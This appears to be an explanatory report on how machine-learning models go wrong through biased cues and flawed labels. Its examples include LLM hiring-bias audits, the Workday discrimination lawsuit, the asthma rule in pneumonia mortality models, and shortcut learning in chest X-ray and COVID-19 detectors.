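| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 0.41 in favour of women |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 0.53 in favour of women |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 0.63 in favour of women |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 0.67 in favour of women |
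| GPT-oss-120b | 45% | 0.68 in favour of women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 0.84 in favour of women |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 1.85 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 5.80 in favour of women |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo, which dates from 2023, favoured men. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, although the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, given the number of models tested. Most of the gaps are small, but their importance depends on how selective the model is. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only a quarter of the candidates, about 28% of women and 22% of men. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted nearly everyone but rejected women about a quarter more often than men.

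The results for race are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured distinctively white names by 2.12 points, while nine of the thirteen later models favoured distinctively Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment, the further training developers use to shape a model's behaviour, reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they had only one model from 2023 to represent its generation.

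Other audits broadly agree on the direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tests models in a Japanese setting, cites Rozado's evaluation of 22 models across 70 professions, where nearly all the models preferred women. It also cites an opposite finding and suggests that the direction may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered wording in the job description. Audits do frame the task differently. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses identical résumés with different names, but one of its questions is how qualified the candidate is, which differs from asking whether to call them.

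These audits change only the name, so they are much stronger evidence of a cue's effect on a model's answers than a press report is. But they would have missed most of what went wrong at Amazon. Both résumés in a pair list the same clubs, colleges and verbs, so a model that ignored names and penalised "women's chess club" would pass. A paired audit could catch this if researchers varied the club instead of the name. It could not detect a flawed label, because a model can treat identical candidates the same and still rank everyone by the wrong standard. The results also don't show how any particular employer's system behaves, since it may use different instructions or a different model.

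### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can challenge systems that researchers can't test from outside. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday in 2023 after companies that use its hiring software had repeatedly rejected him. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the rest of the case continue. The remaining claims mainly allege disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

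In June 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's attempt to narrow an expanded complaint. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* (2026), she kept a claim that the software filters people by "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which may count against people who have been ill. Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits. This defence has the same weakness as Amazon's edits, because a work history can indicate a disability without mentioning it. It has not been proven that Workday's software uses work histories this way.

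ITPro also reported, prematurely, that Judge Lin had cleared the case to proceed as a class action. The June ruling concerned what the plaintiffs may allege, and they did not ask her to certify the classes until September. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reported that, as of 12 November, she had not ruled on the age group and a hearing on the classes was due the following March.

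The plaintiffs' main evidence is statistical. Lawyers discussing the motion in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* report that the plaintiffs' experts found disparities of more than 15 standard deviations for women and more than 18 for Black applicants. The court has not yet tested these figures. If they hold up, they rule out chance, but they don't show how large the gaps are. If a million men and a million women applied and about 90% of each group were rejected, a difference of less than two-thirds of a percentage point in their rejection rates would amount to 15 standard deviations. The disparities could also arise without a biased tool if the groups applied for different jobs.

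The plaintiffs also point out that many rejections arrived soon after the application, often at night or at weekends. This timing suggests that software sent the rejections, but not that the software discriminated. Software applying a simple rule, such as requiring a nursing licence, could also reject applicants quickly and at those hours.

Workday's reply makes it harder to treat the case as evidence about any one model. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company's filings, which describe three features built by two companies and trained on different data. One compares a candidate's skills with the job posting, another rates how well an application fits, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Each customer switches them on and configures them, and Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions. If this is right, a disparity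 across all employers could come from one feature, a few employers' settings, or recruiters' decisions.

A judgment for the plaintiffs could establish that the screening put a protected group at an unlawful disadvantage without establishing why, so it might never settle whether the fault lay in a cue or a label. A settlement would establish even less. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and data that no journalist could get. Under Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, a defendant can also answer a disparate impact claim by showing that its practice is job-related. To show that for a résumé score, Workday or its customers would need evidence that people with higher scores do the job better. Nothing known about Amazon's tool includes that comparison.

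## Reading a model's own rules on asthma and pneumonia

Outsiders can only guess what Amazon's models had learned, but in the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh could read one of their own models rule by rule. They found a rule that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, and following it might have killed patients.

### Whom to treat at home

The team wanted to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper than a hospital stay and usually more comfortable. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal model as one that needs only a few facts about the patient and that a doctor could apply on paper.

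*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the main dataset, which covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The team trained its models on 9,847 of these patients and held out the other 4,352. One method was logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Another was a neural network with about 600 weights. A third was a rule learner, which searched for statements such as "if the patient is under 23 and has enough oxygen in the blood, predict survival". It found 738 rules, and a second program selected between 90 and 427 of them for each finished model.

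Cooper and colleagues measured the death rate among the patients each model rated most likely to survive. When this group made up about 30% of all patients, fewer than 1.5% of its members died with every method. The death rates for any two methods differed by no more than one percentage point at any group size from 10% to 60%.

The neural network had a clearer lead on a second dataset. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives its AUC there as 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used 2,287 patients and counted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. The gap probably overstates the network's advantage. Logistic regression scored 0.83 with 800 training patients and fell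 to 0.77 only with the full 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its inputs. The rule learner scored 0.85. On the larger dataset, the network led logistic regression by only about 0.02.

### The asthma rule

The asthma rule surprised the team because doctors consider asthmatics with pneumonia to be at high risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care because of this risk, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If doctors had used the rule to decide whom to admit, they would have sent asthmatics home without this treatment.

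The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, since it was trained on the same records. The researchers could have tested this by changing "asthma" from no to yes in each patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell, but the published accounts do not mention such a test. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as leaving asthmatics out of the training data or removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about faults they had not found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy was safe. Changing one input can reveal such a fault only if somebody already suspects that input.

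Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but there the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number. They decided to use logistic regression and not to try the neural network on patients.

Neither of the two papers from the 1990s reports the asthma rule, though both list asthma among the inputs. The story comes from the 2015 paper, whose first author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the original project. His account is a recollection after twenty years, which is weaker evidence than a record made at the time. The pattern itself is better supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in a new model trained on the 14,199 patients.

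### A model made of graphs

The new model was a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts that probability to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Terms can be added on this scale without producing a probability above 1 or below 0. β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer together. Ordinary logistic regression makes every fⱼ a straight line and usually omits the pair terms.

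The program first fits a curve for each single feature, then looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Together with the 46 single features, these give the model 56 terms, and a doctor can look at each one as a graph.

A patient with a 10% risk of death has log odds of about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which would raise that patient's risk to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which would raise the risk from 10% to 23% or more.

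Of the 14,199 patients, 10.86% died. The additive model had an AUC of 0.857 on the held-out patients, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Although it is readable, it also did slightly better than random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849), which combine too many decision trees for anyone to read easily. The margins are small, and most of the lead over logistic regression may come from how the models handled numbers such as age. Logistic regression received them in ranges that medical experts had chosen, and the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used the same ranges.

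The model's graphs showed a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients in the last two groups, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating both terms and probably repairing them. Caruana's slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, add heart disease and an obstructed airway to the conditions that seemed protective.

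The model's chest pain term may have a different explanation. The 1997 paper lists this input as "pleuritic" chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause, so the term could reflect the type of pneumonia a patient had rather than the care that followed. A doctor can see from the graph that the pattern needs explaining, but not which explanation is right.

Reading every term also becomes impractical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They suggest sorting each patient's terms, starting with those that raise the risk most. This helps to explain a high score, but a term that wrongly lowers the risk, like asthma, would be at the end of the list, so anyone checking for such faults would do better to start there.

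### A correct forecast and a wrong decision

A hypothetical example shows how the asthma pattern could be both accurate and dangerous. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of whom have asthma, and sends all the patients with asthma to intensive care and the rest to ordinary wards.

| | Die under existing care | Would die if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| 100 asthmatics | 6% | 20% |
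| 900 other patients | 11% | 13% |

A model that learns from these records will predict a 6% risk for asthmatics, and that prediction will be accurate on held-out patients from the same hospital. Suppose the hospital then sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 9%. All 100 asthmatics go home, and 20 of them die instead of 6. Hospital treatment lowers an asthmatic's risk by 14 percentage points and another patient's by only 2, so the hospital has withdrawn care from the group that benefited most from it.

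Treatment affected who died, just as it affected survival in the radiotherapy example. The deaths were recorded correctly and asthma was in fact associated with survival, so this case differs from both the mislabelled hospital bills and the cows on grass. If doctors reliably recognise a danger sign and can treat it effectively, patients with that sign will do better in the records than their condition would suggest. This distortion grows as care improves, and with good enough care the sign will appear protective.

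The readmission model contains a milder example. A few recent outpatient visits raised a patient's predicted risk of returning to hospital, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the patients with that many visits were on dialysis and saw hospital staff once or twice a week. Their frequent visits indicated serious illness, but the care they received may also have kept them from being readmitted. Sepsis alerts can likewise depend on what clinicians have already done for a patient.

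Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on what the model is for. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana points out that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers. An insurer that wants to predict how many of its customers will die of pneumonia next year needs the 6% figure, because asthmatics will still go to intensive care. A "corrected" figure of 20% would make its forecast worse. But the insurer would make the same mistake as the hospital if it used the 6% figure to argue that asthmatics don't need intensive care.

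### Self-defeating predictions

In the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, the model's harmful forecasts came true and its AUC rose. Using the asthma model would instead make its forecast wrong. It predicted a low risk of death for asthmatics, but they would die at more than three times the predicted rate. With the invented numbers, a model that uses only asthma has an AUC of 0.52 before deployment and 0.46 afterwards, which is worse than guessing.

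Monitoring would therefore detect the asthma fault, unlike the one in the radiotherapy example, but only after it had caused extra deaths. Retraining on recent data, the usual response to a drop in performance, would not fix the fault permanently. The new records would show 20% of asthmatics dying, so the retrained model would rate asthma as dangerous and doctors would start admitting asthmatics again. Their death rate would return to 6%, the next retraining would bring back the original rule, and the hospital would again send asthmatics home.

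### Was it intensive care?

Caruana and colleagues state the intensive-care explanation as a fact, but it is an inference. They give no figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care or how their outcomes compared with those of other asthmatics. None of the model's 46 inputs records the treatment a patient received. The claim that asthmatics would face a much higher risk without hospital care is a medical judgement and does not come from the data.

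Caruana's 2017 slides add a second explanation, that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner. If so, the lower risk would be partly real, because an asthmatic who goes home loses the benefit of intensive care but keeps some of the benefit of having caught the infection early.

The asthmatics in the records may also have had milder pneumonia. The database includes only patients admitted to hospital, and a cautious doctor might admit an asthmatic with a mild infection but send home someone equally ill who has no asthma. Asthmatics in hospital would then be less ill on average than the other patients there, and would die less often even if everyone received the same treatment. The model adjusts only imperfectly for blood tests and other signs of illness, because the database stored normal and missing results as the same value. For heart rate that value was zero, and 91% of the patients had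 it.

The intensive-care explanation is the most natural and may well account for most of the pattern. But the case against using the rule holds under all three explanations, because the doctor needs to know how asthmatics would fare at home and the records show how they fared in hospital.

The researchers recognised this gap at the time. Ambrosino and colleagues warn that any model trained on this database relies on the assumption that low-risk hospital patients would do no worse at home, and the same assumption is explicit in the 1997 paper. It is reasonable for a healthy 20-year-old whom the hospital only kept under observation, but not for patients whose risk is low because of their hospital treatment.

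### Why other hospitals might not reveal the fault

External validation can miss this fault, as it can miss a flawed label, because the same pattern appears at other hospitals. Doctors there have had the same training and probably send asthmatics to intensive care too. The pattern was present in the original data even though they came from 78 hospitals in 23 states.

The 2005 paper reports that a related mortality model, built from records of 78 US hospitals, also predicted deaths well among the 2,287 patients in the second dataset, who came from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax in Canada. This is good evidence that the model can forecast deaths under ordinary care in new places, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if doctors began to follow the forecasts.

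Records from a hospital that treated asthmatics differently could expose the problem. Suppose a hospital kept them on ordinary wards and 14% died. The model's prediction of 6% would clearly be wrong, but retraining it on that hospital's records would only change the prediction to 14%, which still isn't the risk at home. The most informative records would come from a hospital that sent asthmatics with serious pneumonia home, but good hospitals avoid doing that.

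### Editing the asthma term

The additive model is easy to repair because its terms are separate. An expert can set the asthma graph to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without changing the other 55 terms. The designers also centred each graph to make its average contribution zero, so removing one does not raise or lower everyone's predicted risk.

In both sets of slides, Caruana advises against removing asthma from the inputs before training. He recommends keeping any suspicious feature, letting the model learn what it can from it, and editing the result afterwards.

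To see why, suppose that 80 of the 100 asthmatics in the invented hospital wheeze, as do 90 of the 900 other patients, and that wheezing does not itself affect the risk of death. A model without the asthma input will still learn that wheezing patients die less often, because almost half of them are asthmatics in intensive care. It will predict a risk of 8.6% for patients who wheeze and 10.9% for those who don't. Under the hospital's 9% cut-off, all 170 wheezing patients would go home, including the 80 asthmatics. The fault would be harder to find because it would now be in the wheezing input, which nobody was checking.

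If asthma stays in the model during training, the asthma term captures the pattern, so the model doesn't attribute it to wheezing. Setting the asthma term to zero afterward gives every patient a predicted risk of about 11%, so no one is wrongly sent home.

The main objection to editing is that the effects of real features are hard to separate. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that correlated features affect one another's graphs. The pneumonia data include a count of each patient's diseases, including asthma, so the graph for that count may contain part of what the model learned about asthma. Chronic lung disease also overlaps with asthma. Some patients will also have unrecorded asthma, which the model may still infer from wheezing after an expert has edited the asthma term. An editor would have to examine all the related terms, including any pairs that involve asthma, and decide how much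 of each reflects treatment.

The editor must also decide what to put in place of the old term, and zero is itself a guess. In the invented hospital, it gives asthmatics a risk of about 11%, when their risk at home would be 20%. That keeps them above the cut-off, but a real model has many other terms, so a 30-year-old asthmatic with good blood results could still come out as low-risk. With the term at zero, asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk, but it doesn't raise it either.

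The held-out test can't help with the choice because it measures how well a model predicts deaths under existing care. The unedited term was correct about those deaths, so a repair will usually lower the score.

### Predicting what would happen at home

A more direct solution is to predict the right quantity from the start. An ordinary risk model estimates the chance of death for patients with features x under whatever care they happened to get. If the only options are home and hospital, this is a weighted average:

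P(death | x) = P(death | x, home) × P(home | x) + P(death | x, hospital) × P(hospital | x)

All the asthmatics in the invented hospital were inpatients, so P(home | x) is zero for them. Their risk at home drops out of the sum, and the model cannot learn it.

Prediction under intervention instead estimates the risk if doctors were to choose a particular treatment, written P(death | x, do(home)). The "do" means that the treatment is set regardless of what doctors would normally choose for such a patient. For an asthmatic, a doctor could then compare a 20% risk at home with a 6% risk in hospital. The radiotherapy hospital also needed this kind of comparison.

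The 1997 paper planned a step in this direction. It would use the second dataset, which included patients treated at home, to predict outcomes separately for the two settings. But simply comparing the two groups would make hospital care look far more dangerous than home care, because doctors had admitted the sicker patients. In the 2005 paper's test set, 5 of the 280 patients treated at home had a bad outcome (1.8%), against 74 of the 406 treated in hospital (18%).

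To estimate the effect of the setting from such records, researchers must compare patients who were alike in everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. They also need some patients of each kind in both settings. The second dataset was promising for the first requirement because it had 158 clinical variables. The second requirement is harder to meet for asthma. If doctors never send home an asthmatic with serious pneumonia, no statistical method can estimate from the records how such a patient would do there. It can only extrapolate from other patients, which is what caused the original error.

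The 2005 paper shows how much can depend on these missing cases. Its neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 patients, 132 of whom had actually been treated in hospital. Five of the 394 had a bad outcome, a slightly lower rate than among the patients the doctors treated at home (5 of 280). The researchers assumed that the 132 hospital patients would have done equally well at home, and on that basis estimated that the network could save the US about $1.5 billion a year, a figure they describe as preliminary. The assumption would be wrong for patients like the asthmatics, for whom it matters most.

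A trial could replace the assumption with evidence. Cooper and colleagues rejected randomly assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital, because that would send some severely ill people home. They proposed randomising the doctors instead, so that only some would see the model's predictions but all would remain free to decide. Researchers would then compare how the two groups of patients fared. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of 1,743 patients in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients overall. Such a trial tests the model together with the doctors who use it, and a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous may ignore a low predicted risk. If only a few dozen of the patients had asthma, the overall results could also hide several extra deaths among them.

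## Testing chest X-ray models at other hospitals

A test at another hospital could miss the asthma fault, because doctors at most hospitals probably treat asthmatics with pneumonia in much the same way. X-ray departments differ more in the scanners they use, the markers they put in the picture and the patients they see, so a model that relies on such details should do worse at another hospital.

### Three hospital systems

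Zech, Badgeley and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three US hospital systems and trained convolutional networks to find signs of pneumonia, using the design of an earlier model, CheXNet. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from one system than in those from the other two.

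| Hospital system | X-rays | With pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

The team trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and held out a fifth of the patients at each system. None of the models was trained on Indiana images, so those images served as an external test for all three. The next table gives their AUCs.

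| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

People usually quote the last two figures in the bottom row. The model trained on both systems scored 0.931 on pooled held-out images and 0.815 in Indiana, a drop too large to be chance. The 0.931 is the odd result, because the same model scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did at least as well in Indiana as at either of the hospitals it was trained on, and better there than the other two models.

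### Why the hospital alone scores 0.86

Imagine a model that ignores the patient's lungs and simply gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images in the pool (91.5%) but only 27,881 of the 138,648 others (20.1%). To work out its AUC, pair a random pneumonia image with a random image without pneumonia. Such a pair can come about in three ways:

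- The pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. This happens 73.1% of the time (0.915 × 0.799), and the model ranks the pair correctly.
- Both images are from the same hospital. This happens 25.2% of the time, and the tie counts as half.
- The pneumonia image is from NIH and the other is from Mount Sinai. This happens 1.7% of the time, and the model gets it wrong.

The AUC is therefore about 0.857 (0.731 + 0.126). Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images, which had a slightly different mix. They added this check only after outside reviewers had seen the analysis.

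The same breakdown explains how a model can score higher on the pool than at either hospital. In almost three-quarters of the pairs, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the image without pneumonia comes from NIH. Given its scores within each hospital, the jointly trained model must have ranked about 98% or more of those pairs correctly to reach 0.931 on the pool.

Some of that may not come from recognising the hospital. The model trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that NIH patients rarely have pneumonia, but its pooled score of 0.862 still implies that it got about 90% of the same pairs right. Pneumonia may have been easier to see in Mount Sinai's patients, many of whom were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Or the model may have learned some other cue at Mount Sinai that was rarer at NIH, such as the look of images from a portable scanner.

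### Naming the hospital from the picture

Zech and colleagues tested whether the images contain information about their source by training a separate network to identify the hospital system. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

The model could identify the hospital partly from the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, since its appearance varied by hospital. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, the model could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions. They suspect this is due to subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

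The problem also exists within one hospital. Another network correctly identified the department for all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency department images in a set of portable X-rays from Mount Sinai. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The hospital's archive also stored the Fujifilm images with their colours inverted, so air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand afterwards.

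Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of X-ray machine helped predict the disease. A model can therefore learn a shortcut even when a hospital builds it only for its own use.

The pneumonia models might still have ignored all this information.

### Changing only how common pneumonia is

Zech and colleagues tested this by building five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. The second column below, calculated as before, gives the AUC that a model would get if it knew only which hospital each patient came from.

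| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Held-out AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its held-out test. As the difference between the hospitals' pneumonia rates grew, the held-out AUC rose from 0.739 to 0.899, while the AUC in Indiana fell from 0.732 to 0.641.

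This is the strongest evidence in the study that the pneumonia models used the hospital as a cue, because the researchers controlled how well the hospital predicted the disease. The rise in the held-out scores is well beyond chance. The fall in Indiana is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals for 0.732 (0.645 to 0.819) and 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730) overlap, and the paper compares each model's Indiana score with its own held-out score, not with the other models' Indiana scores. All four unbalanced models did worse there than the balanced one, but they were tested on the same 39 pneumonia cases, so the four results are not independent.

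The most lopsided datasets also had less varied pneumonia cases. With pneumonia rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, 990 of the 1,000 cases came from one hospital. A model trained on so few cases from elsewhere might do worse in Indiana even if it never used the hospital as a cue.

### Thirty-nine cases and three ways of labelling

The study made five comparisons between a model's held-out score and its score at a hospital system it had not seen. Three showed a significant drop. The other two were both in Indiana, where there were only 39 cases, too few for precise estimates. The NIH model's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.725 there, but the confidence interval of 0.644 to 0.807 is compatible with either a serious drop or an improvement.

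The labels are a bigger problem, because each hospital system's images were labelled differently. In Indiana, people read the radiologists' reports and assigned the labels. NIH used a program with handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, the researchers trained a program on 405 reports they had labelled themselves, and it counted an image as pneumonia if the radiologist explicitly mentioned the disease as a possibility. Part of Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate may therefore reflect this broad definition rather than sicker patients. When a model was tested on another system's images, the scanners, the patients and the definition of pneumonia all changed at once, so a lower score doesn't show which change caused it. This problem affects the artificial datasets less, because each hospital's labelling rule stayed the same while the pneumonia rates changed.

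The AUC is also a poor guide to how a model would work as a screening tool. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately for each test so that the model caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. On the pooled images from two hospitals, a mixture no single radiologist would face, the jointly trained model correctly cleared 71% of the images without pneumonia. It cleared only 23% at NIH alone and 23% in Indiana. In Indiana, it caught 38 of the 39 cases but also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 other images, so only about one alarm in 77 was correct.

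### COVID-19 models

In 2020, many teams published models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high scores. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so several teams took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. The source of an image then matched its label perfectly, so a model could score well by recognizing the source instead of the disease.

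DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind using two datasets. The first combined 112,120 negative NIH images, the same ones Zech and colleagues used, with 408 positive images that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites. The second was meant to be a fairer case because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several. They trained separate models on each dataset and tested them on both.

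The models had AUCs of about 0.99 on held-out images from their own dataset and between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, describes this somewhat inexactly as accuracy falling by half.

The Spanish dataset was no better than the other at preventing shortcut learning. Its two collections came from the same region and were published by the same research group, but they covered different periods and different sets of hospitals. A network can apparently learn a shortcut from even a small difference between collections if that difference always goes with the label.

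DeGrave and colleagues did more than most researchers to rule out other reasons for the drop. Two simpler kinds of model had the same gap, so the size of the network was not the cause. The labels might also have meant different things, because scientific publications tend to print X-rays in which the disease is visible, while the Spanish hospitals labelled patients by laboratory tests, whatever their lungs looked like. The team therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

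They also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a model's prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. In a few hand-edited images, swapping the markers or moving the shoulders shifted the prediction.

The researchers conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of it disappeared on the other dataset, and they argue that some of the remainder probably came from cues that work in both datasets. For example, networks could detect in either dataset whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, as well as the patient's sex. This is plausible, but "a minority" is an estimate, because the researchers didn't measure how much of the remaining score those cues explain.

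The finding also concerns the published methods for training these models. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* explains that research teams usually published instructions rather than finished models, so DeGrave and colleagues had to train their own versions, hundreds in all. Few patients were probably at risk, because DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", since hospitals diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, did reach several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for patient care.

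Other COVID-19 models lost less performance on external data. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* reports an AUC of 0.925 on its internal test and 0.839 and 0.798 on two external ones. *Deep Neural Network Augments Performance of Junior Residents in Diagnosing COVID-19 Pneumonia* reports an AUC of 0.952 internally and 0.859 externally for its model, and the five rival methods it tested also did significantly worse on the external images. These two models lost between a fifth and a third of their advantage over guessing. The second paper suggests that a mismatch between the datasets caused the drop, which could mean that the model relied on a shortcut or that the patients were different.

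The triage model also identified 17 of 38 patients with confirmed COVID-19 whose X-rays had been called normal in radiology reports, while none of the seven radiologists in the study identified more than two. The model raised few false alarms, so it must have detected something in the images that distinguished these patients. This could have been a faint sign of disease that doctors miss or a trace of where and how the hospital took the X-ray. The paper's heat maps pointed to lung lesions, which favours the first explanation without excluding the second.

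A year after the pandemic began, a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues found a lack of X-ray and CT models fit for clinical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) cites that review and names shortcut learning as one major reason. DeGrave and Janizek mainly advise developers to include both positive and negative cases from every hospital in a study. This would have prevented the perfect match between source and label, but hospitals with very different rates of disease could still produce the weaker link that Zech and colleagues found.

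### Two scanners of the same model

A scanner's brand can reveal the hospital or ward, so developers might try to remove signs of it from the images. Selby and colleagues list the manufacturer among the known shortcuts in chest X-rays and offer free software that evens out brightness and contrast between manufacturers. They developed and tested it on images from 39 centres in seven countries. It completely removed the text and markers from 88.5% of test images (another 8.9% had none).

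Developers may not be able to find such cues in the hospital's records. The file header that should describe the X-ray gave the view direction in only 56.5% of the files, and relying on it would have mislabeled a side view as frontal in 2.9% of those.

Buying identical machines doesn't solve the problem either. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied a newer technique in which laser pulses make tissue give off ultrasound, letting doctors map its blood and oxygen. They examined four devices of the same model, the MSOT Acuity Echo, and found that each left its own pattern of noise, partly because some had faulty sensors.

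For the main experiments, they used calf images from two of the four devices. The images came from 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. After the team had corrected every flaw it knew how to correct, a network could still tell the two devices apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Given only a square of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the picture, a network reached an AUC of 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with only one. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

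Bender and colleagues then varied the correlation between device and disease in the training data, measured by the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no variables. With no correlation, the disease model worked equally well on both devices. With a correlation of 0.5, it did well only on test images that preserved the correlation. It leaned towards "diseased" on one device and "healthy" on the other. With a perfect correlation, its answers depended only on the device.

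The bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25. If equal numbers of people use each device and half of all users are ill, this means that 62.5% of the people on one device have the disease, compared with 37.5% on the other. Such a difference could easily arise if one clinic sees sicker patients. In the pooled data from Mount Sinai and NIH, the correlation between hospital and pneumonia is about 0.49.

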